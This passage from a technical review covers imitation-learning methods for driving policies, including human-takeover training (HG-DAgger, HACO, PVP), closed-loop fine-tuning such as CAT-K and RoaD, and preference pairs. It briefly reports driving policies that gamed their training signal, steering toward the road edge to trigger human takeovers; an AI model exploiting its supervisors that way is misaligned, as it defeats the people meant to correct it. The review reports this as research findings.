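| py123d_garage | 0.774 | 63 | 0.457 | 55.2 | 88.6 |
| openpilot as shipped | 0.377 | 247 | 0.182 | 11.2 | 80.5 |
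| *Lao Siji* | 0.907 | 35 | 0.460 | 49.4 | 88.7 |

*Lao Siji*'s lead over py123d_garage disappears when the simulator follows the raw plans of both, which score 0.785 and 0.774. The lead comes from a rule that limits speed behind other vehicles, which py123d_garage can't use because it has no estimate of the vehicle ahead. *Lao Siji* also used the 433 scenes to choose its recipe and rules, so better evidence comes from the challenge's private test, where the submitted version ranked third, and from HUGSIM, on which no version was trained. Odyssey is less independent because 68 of its 100 routes share recordings with the training scenes.

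After offline training, the five rounds raised the score by 0.142, and all but 0.027 of that gain came from the first two. Leaving the labelled corrections out of the final training lowered the score by 0.117. Removing recorded frames with a displaced view lowered it by 0.063, even though all the rollouts remained in the dataset. The two kinds of data may complement each other, because displaced views surround every recorded frame, while rollouts contain only states that an earlier policy reached.

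More human data didn't substitute for corrections. Directly imitating the human logs from the training scenes lowered the score by 0.071, and using the human's speed as a target brought no measurable gain. Even matching the exact location and duration of the human's stops didn't help, partly because the replayed traffic doesn't react, so a car that sets off slightly late after a correct stop gets hit from behind.

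The policy still has trouble at junctions. Left turns have the lowest average score, 0.72. Across three training runs, the car had ten front collisions on left turns, and in nine of them it hit crossing or oncoming traffic. Of the 35 front collisions where the human driver's timing is known, the policy was ahead of the human in 31, by a median of two seconds. The teacher tends to raise speeds, which may contribute, but no experiment removed only that effect.

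*Lao Siji* isn't strictly reward-free. The policy's loss includes a clearance penalty, which is a numerical score of its driving, and most of the dataset excludes everything after the first infraction, as the benchmark's scoring program defines it. OPTED, another method for AlpaSim, uses reward indirectly, because its teacher learned by reinforcement learning.

The clearance penalty may not be essential when a teacher labels the states, but no experiment switched the penalty off for those states. Without a teacher, the unlabelled states raised the score by 0.111, and most of this gain disappeared when the penalty was off. With a teacher, removing the unlabelled states changed the score by only 0.008, which is within the noise. But the labelled states carried the same penalty, so this result doesn't show whether the teacher's corrections would have been enough without it.

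## What can be learned from a human driver who takes over?

The experts in the correction experiments so far were computer programs. A human who labels states while the policy drives has to turn a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that people can't drive well without feedback and that constant labelling exhausts them. To correct a drift, a driver normally turns the wheel slightly, feels the car respond and then straightens the wheel. If the car doesn't respond, the driver may keep turning, and DAgger stores the exaggerated angle as the right action.

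When DAgger shares control by picking the human or the policy at random at each step, the car can seem slow to respond, and people change how they steer to compensate. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) tested this version in a simulator, with the human controlling 85% of the steps in the first round and 44% in the fifth. The policies became less stable in the later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that worse labels were the cause.

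### Who decides when control changes hands

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) gives the human either full control or none. The policy drives until the human judges that the car is in an unsafe state. The human then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the human's actions during these recoveries go into the dataset, so every label comes from someone who was driving at the time.

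The takeovers also help to identify risky states. HG-DAgger trains several networks and measures how much their outputs differ, a quantity called doubt. It uses the average doubt at the last quarter of the takeovers as the threshold for risk. In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from states above the threshold as when it started from states below it.

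Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger uses a second network to decide when the expert drives. The network predicts from the camera image whether the policy's steering differs from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, the expert takes over, and only those frames are added to the dataset. In the racing simulator TORCS, the policy drove its test tracks without a failure after three rounds, and it learned faster than a DAgger policy trained on the same number of frames.

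The expert in TORCS was a rule-based program, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could take over on request. People would need a warning, and Zhang and Cho report a similar trend in one run where the network predicted disagreement a second ahead. The network's training labels also ignore braking, so a policy that steers correctly towards a stopped car may keep control.

### What one takeover reveals

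Suppose a human supervises the drifting car from the earlier example and takes over when it is 60 cm off centre, after about four and a half seconds. The human steers back for two seconds and lets go. At 10 frames per second, the log has 20 frames of corrective action. The takeover is evidence that the policy did something wrong in the roughly 45 frames before it, but it doesn't show which frame was at fault or what the human would have done instead. If the human left an earlier stretch alone, that is weak evidence of approval, because the driving may have been good, merely tolerable, or bad while the human was looking elsewhere.

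HG-DAgger learns from the 20 corrective frames and discards the rest. These frames don't show what to do when the car is 20 cm off centre and still heading outwards, because the human had not yet intervened at that point. The retrained policy might therefore keep drifting until the car reaches positions like those in the corrective frames. DAgger's labels would cover the whole drift.

### Charging the policy for a takeover

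Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) also uses the evidence against the policy. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, adapt a tool from reinforcement learning, the value function $Q(s,a)$. It normally estimates the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. HACO has no reward from the simulator, so it trains $Q$ to prefer the human's action $a_h$ to the policy's action $a_n$ wherever the human was driving:

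$$\min_Q\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-Q(s,\hat a)\big)^2+I\,\big(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat a$ is the action the car executed, and $I$ is 1 while the human drives and 0 otherwise. The target $y$ is the discounted value of the next state plus a bonus for varied actions, which encourages exploration. The preference for human actions also affects the values of earlier steps through $y$.

A policy that only maximises $Q$ can exploit the human. When Li and colleagues trained one this way, it drove straight for the road edge, where the human always took over, and it failed every test drive. HACO therefore charges a cost at the first step of each takeover:

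$$C=1-\frac{a_n\cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration, and the cost depends on the angle between the human's action and the policy's. With the wheel straight, the cost is 2 if one action is full throttle and the other is full braking, and 0 if one is full throttle and the other is light throttle. A second value function adds up the expected future costs, and the policy maximises the first value minus the second.

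The penalty for a takeover depends on the cosine similarity between the policy's action and the human's, so it is small when the two are similar. It takes this form because people take over late. By the time the human reacts, the policy may already be correcting its error, and a fixed penalty would punish the correction. With a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover, the policy learned to stay at its starting point.

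HACO isn't strictly reward-free, although Li and colleagues describe it that way because it never receives the simulator's reward. Its policy minimises the sum of $C$ over time, so $C$ acts as a negative reward, as in reinforcement learning. The human's actions determine this reward, and no engineer had to define good driving.

### Fixed values instead of a cost

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) has no separate cost. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, set the value of the human's action to +1 and that of the rejected action to −1:

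$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{takeovers}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{all steps}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

The policy then learns to choose the action with the highest value. The second expectation spreads the values to steps where the human did not intervene, by making each action's value slightly lower than that of the best action in the next state $s'$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an action one step before a state with a value of 1 has a value of 0.99, and an action 50 steps before it has a value of about 0.6. Without this spreading, the success rate in one test fell from 86% to 22%.

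The best known action at a takeover is the human's, so the formula spreads the +1 back to earlier steps but not the −1. Steps that led the car into trouble can therefore gain value, although the takeover is evidence against them. In the version for continuous steering, a network approximates the best action, so some of the −1 may also spread back early in training. HACO's cost does reach earlier steps, because it depends on what the policy itself would do next.

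### Are +1 and −1 a reward under another name?

Peng and colleagues first considered a reward of +1 for the human's actions and −1 for the policy's actions that the human rejected. They couldn't apply the −1 because the car never executed the rejected action, so the next state is unknown. With only the +1, the policy learned to drive badly because it earned reward when the human took over.

Setting a value instead of a reward limits this incentive. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of +1 per step makes ten steps of human control worth 9.6 and permanent control worth 100, while a value set to +1 stays at 1 however long the human drives.

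Any value function still implies a reward, $r=Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. If all the human's actions in a takeover have a value of 1, the implied reward is 0.01 per step, so PVP contains a small reward for acting like the human.

However, the numbers don't measure how well the car drives. An action that would have scraped a kerb and one that would have killed a pedestrian both get −1, because −1 means only that the human preferred another action. In this respect PVP resembles an imitation loss, and it is fair to call its training signal "reward-free".

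Driving scores did influence the experiments in other ways. The human supervisors knew how the simulators calculated success and route completion, and Peng and colleagues reported results from the checkpoint that did best in testing. With the simulator's handcrafted reward added to PVP's loss, success fell from 86% to 76% in the MetaDrive simulator and from 73% to 47% in CARLA, apparently in single runs.

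### Projecting the correction forward

A careful human takes over before the car is in danger, so the log contains no states from the danger itself. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with predicted states. Every second, a program predicts where the car will go over the next second if it repeats its current action, and displays the path. If the path looks dangerous, the human drives for the next second. The program then assumes that the human's action would also be better than the policy's in the first $L$ predicted states $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_L$. Training minimises

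$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a_h|\tilde s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n|\tilde s)\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a_h|s)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The first term makes the human's action more likely relative to the policy's in the predicted states. The second is ordinary behaviour cloning on the states where the human drove.

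The assumption becomes less accurate the further ahead the label is copied. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second towards a lorry stopped 40 metres away, and the human brakes at 2.8 metres per second squared, just enough to stop in time. After another 0.4 seconds without braking, the car would have to brake at 3.3, so the copied label is slightly too weak. After a full second it would have to brake at 4.5, and a car that followed the copied label would hit the lorry at about 33 km/h. In MetaDrive, a horizon of four steps, or 0.4 seconds, worked best.

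Both terms of the loss are necessary. When a network trained by reinforcement learning took the human's place, the full method succeeded in 81% of test drives, behaviour cloning on the takeovers in 42%, and the preference term alone in 4%. These comparisons therefore depend indirectly on a reward, but the experiments with a real human don't.

### From a few minutes of supervision

All three methods were tested with real people in MetaDrive, which generates roads with heavy traffic and obstacles and gives the policy distances instead of images. The success rate is the share of drives in unfamiliar scenes that reach the destination without help.

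| Training method | Steering wheel, up to 50,000 steps | Keyboard, up to 51,000 steps | Gamepad, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1% | 7% | 0% |
| HG-DAgger | 4% | 5% | not given |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 64% | 47% | 23% |
| HACO | 83% | 14% | 11% |
| PVP | not given | 86% | 46% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | not given | not given | 76% |
| Human driver | 98% | 97% | 95% |

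Li and colleagues used a steering wheel, Peng and colleagues used a keyboard, and Cai and colleagues used a gamepad. HACO trained for about 50 minutes, and the human drove for 8,316 of its 30,000 steps. Predictive Preference Learning trained for 12 minutes, and the human drove for 2,900 steps. SAC, a reinforcement learning method that received the simulator's handcrafted reward, reached 82% after a million steps, equivalent to 28 hours of driving.

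Intervention Weighted Regression is also plain imitation, but it gives more weight to the takeover frames, which may explain much of its lead over HG-DAgger. The gaps were smaller in CARLA, where training and testing used the same town. PVP succeeded in 73% of drives there, Intervention Weighted Regression in 60%, HG-DAgger in 47% and behaviour cloning in 20%.

The control device, the supervisor and chance may all have contributed to HACO's drop from 83% to 14%, and many of the comparison methods were run only once. The ranking within a column is therefore more informative than a comparison across columns, though even that ranking could change with another supervisor.

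### Supervisors with different habits

*HACO*'s results also depended on when people intervened. It reached its 83% with short, frequent takeovers, but only 40%, in a single run, with rare, long ones. People also tend to slow down when they take over, and Li and colleagues blame this for policies that drive slowly and yield too often at junctions.

*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that the same person can also act differently in the same state, because people rely on memory as well as on what they see. The theory of random experts suggests that such variation may do little damage when the actions are all harmless. Disagreement about whether to intervene is more serious for PVP, because one supervisor may give −1 to a merge that another would leave alone. PVP's five human subjects were all students in their twenties or aged 30, with driving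 licences and experience of video games, so this sample gives little evidence of how widely drivers differ.

### Fewer takeovers, fewer lessons

As a policy improves, the human driver takes over less often, which leaves fewer corrections to learn from. HG-DAgger's last training round contained fewer labels because the driver rarely had to intervene. PVP draws half of every training batch from takeovers, however rare they are. Without this balanced sampling, policies sometimes lost the ability to accelerate from a standstill, even after several demonstrations, and the success rate in CARLA fell from 73% to 33%.

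Reusing recorded takeovers doesn't provide new ones. If a car averages 50 km/h and needs a five-second takeover every 1,000 km, 20 hours of supervision produce five seconds of corrections. Company fleets can collect more, but their drivers also have to stay alert throughout, because a stretch without a takeover is evidence that the car drove well only if the driver was paying attention.

### Letting a real car make mistakes

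Supervision doesn't prevent every crash. Peng and colleagues counted about 77 crashes during 40,000 steps of PVP training, or 1.9 per thousand steps. A human driving alone with the keyboard had 1.3 per thousand, so the difficulty of the game explains many of PVP's crashes. The reinforcement learning method TD3 had 1,740 crashes over a million steps, or 1.7 per thousand. PVP had far fewer crashes in total because it trained for fewer steps, though its rate per step was slightly higher.

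Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger in a real car with simulated obstacles. One person drove with an extra steering wheel and pedals while watching the simulated road, and a safety driver monitored the car. In roughly a kilometre of testing per method, behaviour cloning hit a simulated car once and left the road six times. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that the results have limited statistical significance because the tests were so short. They also consider the method unsuitable where a human can't quickly recognise and react to danger, which rules out some situations where corrections would be most useful.

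Recent research has not closed this gap. Yang and colleagues list human takeover logs among the newer sources of feedback, but also list limited real-vehicle evaluation as a difficulty for the field. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) attribute the scarcity of academic work to a lack of open takeover data, and use a scripted expert in CARLA in place of a human driver. This expert applies the same takeover rule every time, so the experiment leaves out the delays and inconsistencies of human supervisors.

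## Can the recorded human trajectory serve as the correction?

Human takeovers are scarce, but ordinary driving logs are plentiful and record where the human went next from each position. A car that has drifted slightly off the recorded path can use that path as its target, even though nobody demonstrated the return. Closed-loop supervised fine-tuning applies this idea by training a policy on its own simulated rollouts. It needs neither an expert to query nor a score for the driving, so it is the closest method to strictly reward-free training in closed loop.

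An older method, Data as Demonstrator, trained models to return from a simulated state to the next recorded one. It fails when the rollout reflects a different intention from the log. If the human turned left at a junction and the policy reasonably goes straight on, then a few seconds later the correction runs across a pavement towards the street the human took.

### Staying close enough to the log

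CAT-K (Closest Among Top-K) avoids this by steering the rollout. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, developed it for traffic simulation, where one policy moves every road user in a scene. The policy chooses from a vocabulary $V$ of 2,048 short movements, called tokens, each lasting half a second. After ordinary behaviour cloning, fine-tuning repeats these steps:

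1. Place each road user at its recorded starting position.
2. Compute the policy's probability for every token and keep the $K$ likeliest.
3. Execute whichever of these $K$ tokens brings the road user closest to its recorded position half a second later.
4. Store as the training target whichever token in the whole vocabulary would have brought it closest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the scene ends, then raise the probability of the stored targets with the cross-entropy loss.

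If $f(s_t,c)$ is the state that token $c$ leads to and $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the recorded state, the executed token $c_t$ and the target $\hat c_t$ are

$$c_t=\arg\min_{c\,\in\,\text{top }K} d\big(f(s_t,c),\hat s_{t+1}\big),\qquad \hat c_t=\arg\min_{c\,\in\,V} d\big(f(s_t,c),\hat s_{t+1}\big)$$

The distance $d$ is the average gap between the corners of the two vehicle outlines.

In an invented example, the vocabulary has five sideways movements and $K=3$. The human eases left around a parked van and is 20 cm left of the original line of travel after one step and 40 cm after two. The policy is more likely to go straight.

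| Sideways movement | Probability, step 1 | Distance from log, step 1 | Probability, step 2 | Distance from log, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm left | 3% | 20 cm | 8% | 0 cm |
| 20 cm left | 7% | 0 cm | 45% | 20 cm |
| None | 55% | 20 cm | 30% | 40 cm |
| 20 cm right | 25% | 40 cm | 15% | 60 cm |
| 40 cm right | 10% | 60 cm | 2% | 80 cm |

In step 1, the three most likely movements are straight ahead, 20 cm right and 40 cm right. Straight ahead ends closest to the log, so the simulator executes it, but the stored target is 20 cm left. The car is now 20 cm from where the human was. In step 2, the simulator picks 20 cm left from the three most likely movements, and the target is 40 cm left, which would bring the car back to the log. The human never moved 40 cm in one step, so behaviour cloning on this log could not have supplied that label.

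$K$ controls how far the rollout can stray from the log. At $K=1$, the policy always takes its most likely action, while at $K=2{,}048$ the rollout follows the log as closely as the tokens allow and the method reduces to behaviour cloning.

CAT-K is strictly reward-free because the distance to the recorded trajectory, like an imitation loss, isn't a score of the driving. Other methods turn the same distance into a reward for reinforcement learning.

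### What happens without the guidance

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same cloned model in several ways and measured how closely the resulting traffic resembled real traffic in 880 validation scenes from WOSAC, the traffic simulation contest described earlier:

| Fine-tuning | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 |
| More behaviour cloning | 0.7590 |
| Rollouts of the likeliest token | 0.6361 |
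| Rollouts drawn from the five likeliest tokens | 0.6478 |
| The same, leaving out rollouts far from the log | 0.6860 |
| CAT-K with $K=5$ | 0.7423 |
| CAT-K with $K=32$ | 0.7616 |
| CAT-K with $K=64$ | 0.7602 |

Training on unguided rollouts hurt the model far more than training on guided rollouts helped it. Even CAT-K made the model worse when $K$ was 5, presumably because the five tokens often included none that followed the human's path. Randomly disturbing the recorded paths, much like the pushes and displaced views described earlier, did not help either. Zhang and colleagues think such noise produces states that the policy would rarely reach.

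With CAT-K, the small model's score on the contest's leaderboard rose from 0.7591 to 0.7702, above the 0.7614 of a model 14 times larger. Some of that gain came from other changes, since a carefully tuned version of the small model reached 0.7671 with behaviour cloning alone.

CAT-K also improved a policy that drives a single car based on detected objects and a map. Its collision rate fell from 5.7% to 4.2%, and its rate of leaving the road fell from 0.53% to 0.35%. If these are shares of the 880 scenes, the second improvement is about two scenes. Fine-tuning on unguided rollouts reduced collisions almost as much, to 4.3%, but raised the rate of leaving the road to 1.4%. Guidance therefore seems to matter less when only one car has to follow its recorded trajectory.

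### Adapting the method to camera images

CAT-K relies on conditions that a camera-based driving policy rarely meets. Such a policy may output a trajectory several seconds long instead of choosing one of 2,048 tokens. A controller with delays and noise then executes the trajectory, so nobody can compute exactly which output would bring the car back to the log. The policy also tends to produce similar trajectories each time, so there may be none near the human's. CAT-K also generates new rollouts at every training step, which takes too much compute when a simulator has to render the camera views.

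Rollouts as Demonstrations (RoaD; Garcia-Cobo et al.) samples 64 random trajectories from the policy instead of listing its likeliest tokens, and executes the one closest to the log over the next two seconds. The policy then trains by behaviour cloning on the guided rollout itself, with no separate target, as if a human had driven it. By default, RoaD generates the rollouts once and reuses them throughout training.

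Training on its own behaviour teaches the policy something only because of the selection. In the first step of the van example, the policy moves 20 cm left with a probability of 7%. At least one of 64 random draws will be that movement in 99% of cases, and RoaD will then execute it and make it likelier. With unselected draws, the average update would be zero at the start of training, since

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\,|\,o)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\,|\,o)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

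Sometimes even the best of the 64 trajectories is more than 3 metres from the log, averaged over those two seconds. A recovery mode then blends the trajectory into the human's:

$$\tilde s'_{t+k}=(1-\lambda_k)\,\tilde s_{t+k}+\lambda_k\,s^E_{t+k},\qquad \lambda_k=\min(1,\,k/30)$$

Here $\tilde s_{t+k}$ is the position the policy planned for $k$ steps ahead, and $s^E_{t+k}$ is the recorded position. At ten steps per second, if the policy's plan runs parallel to the log at a distance of 4 metres, the corrected path is 2 metres from the log after 1.5 seconds and meets it after 3 seconds.

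### RoaD's results

On WOSAC, which did not require the recovery mode, RoaD scored 0.7847 and CAT-K 0.7846, so the simpler target did not lower the score. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues list the base model at 0.7591, but that score is probably not comparable with the other two. It also appears in the original CAT-K results, where CAT-K scored only 0.7702. CAT-K's score for realistic movement is the same in both sets of results, but its score for staying on the map rose from 0.8749 to 0.9177, which suggests that the calculation of the map score changed.

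A separate test on the 880 validation scenes is fairer. The base model scored 0.7653, while RoaD scored 0.7664 with rollouts generated once, 0.7669 with new ones every two passes through the data, and 0.7673 with constantly refreshed ones. Reusing one set of rollouts therefore lowered the score by only 0.0009 compared with constant refreshing, but even constant refreshing improved on the base model by only 0.0020. The 0.0011 gain from a single set is about what more behaviour cloning achieved in the CAT-K experiments, and Garcia-Cobo and colleagues don't report the variation between training runs for this test.

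The effect was much larger in AlpaSim, where a policy trained on 20,000 hours of human driving worked from rendered camera views. The fine-tuning data came from 8,251 reconstructed scenes with three 20-second rollouts each, or about 138 hours. The driving score in this experiment is the average distance in kilometres between incidents, not CARLA's percentage. The test used 920 difficult scenes that were not in the fine-tuning data:

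| Training | Driving score | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.444 | 5.3% | 28.3% |
| More behaviour cloning on real logs | 0.422 | 6.3% | 27.8% |
| Human trajectories re-rendered in the simulator | 0.499 | 4.6% | 25.8% |
| RoaD without expert guidance | 0.485 | 5.8% | 25.4% |
| RoaD without the recovery mode | 0.503 | 5.2% | 24.9% |
| RoaD | 0.630 | 2.4% | 21.0% |

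Garcia-Cobo and colleagues report this as a 41% higher driving score and 54% fewer collisions. The control with re-rendered human trajectories shows that adapting to the simulator's images accounts for some of the gain, but less than a third. The policy still had an incident every 630 metres, partly because the test counted everything outside the lane markings as off the road.

Without the recovery mode, RoaD was barely better than copying the re-rendered human driving. Much of its benefit therefore depends on the stretches where that mode adjusted the policy's plan towards the recorded human trajectory. The policy then trains on those stretches, so the human trajectory still supplies part of the target, much as it does in CAT-K.

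RoaD's gain was smaller with an image renderer not used in training. On 75 scenes with dense traffic, RoaD raised the score from 0.28 to 0.75 with the training renderer and from 0.33 to 0.58 with the other. The first result has an uncertainty of ±0.23.

### Letting the policy drift

CAT-K and RoaD both keep the rollout near the log. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) lets the rollout drift but still uses the log as the target. Its model predicts several six-second trajectories for the car. In training, the simulator executes the first two seconds of one trajectory, the model predicts again from wherever the car ended up, and the loss compares the new prediction with the rest of the human's recorded path. The process repeats after four seconds. Ordinary open-loop training continues alongside this.

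The log still partly guides the rollout, because the simulator executes the trajectory that was closest to the log at the start. If the human turned left, the simulator will probably execute a left turn. This choice may explain why drifting did not cause the damage seen in the traffic experiments. The rollouts are also short, and a related paper's loss gives little weight to later predictions. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) weights the predictions after two and four seconds at only 10% and 1% of the open-loop prediction.

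The tests varied how often the model replans. More frequent replanning gives a model newer information about traffic, but also feeds its own errors back to it more often. The table shows the share of collisions on nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives:

| Time between predictions | Open-loop training | Closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 2.97% | 2.96% |
| 2 seconds | 2.49% | 2.38% |
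| 0.5 seconds | 3.95% | 3.08% |

The two models performed equally well when they made a single prediction. When they replanned every half second, their collision rates were indistinguishable for the first 1.5 seconds and then diverged, as expected if errors compound. Closed-loop training reduced departures from the road from 5.65% to 1.86%. On two other datasets, it reduced collisions at the same replanning rate by 35% and 17%. It did not eliminate compounding error, since the model still had more collisions when it replanned every half second than when it replanned every two seconds.

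These models are not complete driving policies, because they receive no route and the simulator moves the car directly to the positions they predict, without a controller or camera images.

### Recovering from an error or avoiding it in hindsight

Urban Driver (Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues, 2021) also trained a policy on simulated rollouts without a reward. Its simulator was differentiable, so it was possible to calculate how a small change in an early action would alter the rest of the rollout. Yadav and colleagues argue against using that calculation.

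Let $s_1$ be the state after the first executed stretch and $\ell_1$ the imitation loss of the prediction made there. A change in the weights $\theta$ affects this loss in two ways:

$$\frac{d\ell_1}{d\theta}=\left.\frac{\partial\ell_1}{\partial\theta}\right|_{s_1}+\frac{\partial\ell_1}{\partial s_1}\,\frac{ds_1}{d\theta}$$

The first term improves the prediction from the state the car actually reached. The second changes the earlier prediction so that the car reaches a different state. Urban Driver uses both terms, while Yadav and colleagues drop the second by treating $s_1$ as fixed.

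The second term is useful because it can teach the policy to avoid drifting. But it can also lower the loss by leading the car to states from which prediction is easy, which gives the policy less practice at recovering. Yadav and colleagues call this regretting a mistake instead of rectifying it.

The recorded trajectory can even leak information about the future. Suppose human drivers approach a junction identically, then half turn left and half turn right. If the simulator executes whichever predicted trajectory is closest to the log, it executes the left-turning one only when the human later turned left. The second term then favours a left-turning trajectory that moves 30 cm to the left early on, because the network can infer from this position which way the human is about to go. This adds a small early error but makes the next prediction easier. On the road, there is no log for selecting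 the trajectory, so the early movement only makes the driving worse.

The experiments fit this account without proving it. Yadav and colleagues trained models that replanned every 1.5, 2 or 3 seconds. Each model trained with the second term had its fewest collisions at the interval used in training, while those trained without it also worked well at shorter intervals. In a similar comparison by Yadav and Meisen, dropping the term increased collisions by 6 to 12% when the model replanned every 2 to 6 seconds, but reduced them by 23 to 37% at shorter intervals. Yadav and Meisen attribute this to leaked information about the recorded future. Both comparisons used the researchers' own prediction model, so they don't show how much the problem affected Urban Driver.

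### How far from the log the correction still works

All of these methods assume that the car should return to the human's trajectory. That becomes less true as the car gets further away, and the log specifies times as well as places. Suppose the human drives steadily at 15 metres per second and the policy, after braking too long, is 10 metres behind at the same speed. To reach the human's recorded position four seconds later, the car has to cover 70 metres instead of 60. With constant acceleration, it arrives at 20 metres per second, so training on this target would teach the policy to speed, even though the path is safe enough.

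Yadav and colleagues reply that impossible targets should cause abrupt driving or failed returns, and they found neither. With replanning every half second, sudden changes in acceleration exceeded the comfort limit in 0.10% of cases after closed-loop training and in 0.44% after open-loop training. There could still be a few dangerous targets that don't show in these averages. Large gaps weren't rare either, since the most probable trajectory ended an average of 7.9 metres from the human's position.

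The other methods limit the damage by keeping the car close or by relying less on the log as the distance grows. Rollout-retrieval learning, which Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed for nuPlan, does the latter explicitly. It finds states shortly before a failure, a near miss or a conflict with the human's behaviour, and rates up to 1,024 candidate trajectories from each. Resemblance to the log counts for less the further away the car is:

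| Method | Use of the log | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | Always the target | No fixed distance; the choice among $K$ tokens keeps the car close |
| RoaD | Guides the choice of trajectory | Blends the plan into the log beyond 3 metres |
| Yadav and colleagues | Always the target | No fixed distance; the rollout ends after 6 seconds |
| Rollout-retrieval learning | 80% of a candidate's rating within 1 metre, 5% up to 5 metres | Ignores the log beyond 5 metres |

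Zhang and colleagues avoided a fixed distance because the right distance depends on the situation. A 3-metre deviation, for example, matters less on a motorway than in a car park. Rollout-retrieval learning also uses heading and speed, so a car within a metre of the log but turned 20 degrees from it counts as further away.

When testing RoaD, Garcia-Cobo and colleagues discarded rollouts in which the car got more than 4 metres from the log, because the rendered images become unreliable there. The results are therefore limited to roughly the range in which the log is still a sensible target.

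Rollout-retrieval learning replaces the log with a rule-based score for safety, staying on the road, following the route, progress and comfort. This score makes up 10% of a candidate's rating near the log, 65% at medium distance and 80% beyond 5 metres. The method therefore uses an indirect reward, mostly in the states where the log is least informative, so it is not strictly reward-free.

Gong and colleagues also tested fine-tuning guided by the recorded trajectory. Their base planner scored 60.7 on a set of difficult nuPlan scenes. Repeated fine-tuning in the style of RoaD raised the score to 67.3 after two rounds, but it fell to 63.6 after five. With targets from the new rating, the score was 79.5 after four rounds and 76.2 after five. It reached 83.5 when training also revisited earlier corrections. Gong and colleagues attribute the decline under RoaD-style fine-tuning to misleading targets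 and forgetting. Forgetting alone could explain some of it, since the score with their own targets also fell in the fifth round when training didn't revisit earlier corrections.

The baseline was not RoaD itself, which normally generates its rollouts only once. When Garcia-Cobo and colleagues tried a second round of rollouts with RoaD, the results were also mixed. The car drove further between incidents (0.661 km, up from 0.630 km), but collisions rose from 2.4% to 4.2%.

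The score of 83.5 is also weak evidence of performance in unfamiliar scenes, because Gong and colleagues collected their corrections in the same scenes they used for testing. The baseline had the same advantage, so comparing the two scores is still informative.

### When other drivers would have reacted

A log can become a poor guide even if the car stays on the recorded path. Suppose the human driver slowed down and a bus pulled out in front. If the policy arrives slightly faster, a real bus driver might wait, but in log replay the bus pulls out regardless. The policy then learns to brake for a bus that might have stayed at the kerb. In other scenes, it learns to rely on a gap that a real driver would have closed.

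nuPlan offers a way to see how much a recorded trajectory depends on the recorded traffic. Gong and colleagues list the scores for replaying the human's exact driving. On the difficult scenes, it scores 86.0 when the other vehicles also replay their logs and 68.8 when they react. On two broader sets of scenes, the score falls from 93.5 to 80.3 and from 94.0 to 75.9. Reacting traffic isn't harder for every driver, since the base planner's score on the difficult scenes rose from 60.7 to 65.3. The human's timing was right for what the other drivers did that day, and a replay can't adjust it. However, the reacting vehicles follow a simple rule and may cause conflicts that real drivers would avoid.

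The obvious remedy is to let other road users react during training. Yadav and Meisen trained a second network to control them. To keep the traffic from wandering off, they gave the network a later position from each road user's recording as a goal. In each rollout, the network controlled about half of the surrounding road users, and the rest replayed their logs. Collisions fell by up to 27% on nuScenes and by up to 79% at a busy intersection in Frankfurt, compared with open-loop training.

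More of this improvement came from closed-loop training than from the simulated reactions. When the model replanned every second on nuScenes, it collided in 2.74% of cases after open-loop training, 2.24% after closed-loop training with log replay, 2.10% with fully simulated traffic and 2.00% with the mixture. When it replanned every half second, training with fully simulated traffic led to more collisions than training with log replay (3.35% against 3.08%).

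In a revised version of *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav and colleagues say that the attempt to make traffic reactive failed. The goals were so informative that the simulated vehicles nearly repeated their recorded paths. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of traffic that barely reacted. All the tests also used log replay, in which a policy gains nothing from learning how other drivers respond.

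## What do comparisons between trajectories add?

A car that has fallen 10 metres behind the recorded human driver has no good target in the log, because catching up would mean speeding. A person comparing two plans for that car can still tell that closing the gap gently is better than racing to catch up. A preference pair records this judgement as two candidate trajectories for the same situation, with one marked as better. Nobody has to demonstrate the ideal trajectory or score either candidate.

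Pairs can also carry information that an imitation loss ignores. Suppose the human stops 3 metres behind a lorry. A plan that stops 4 metres earlier and a plan that goes 4 metres further have the same final displacement error, but only the second hits the lorry. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a similar braking case in *DriveDPO* to argue that copying alone can't separate safe deviations from dangerous ones.

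### How DPO turns a comparison into a loss

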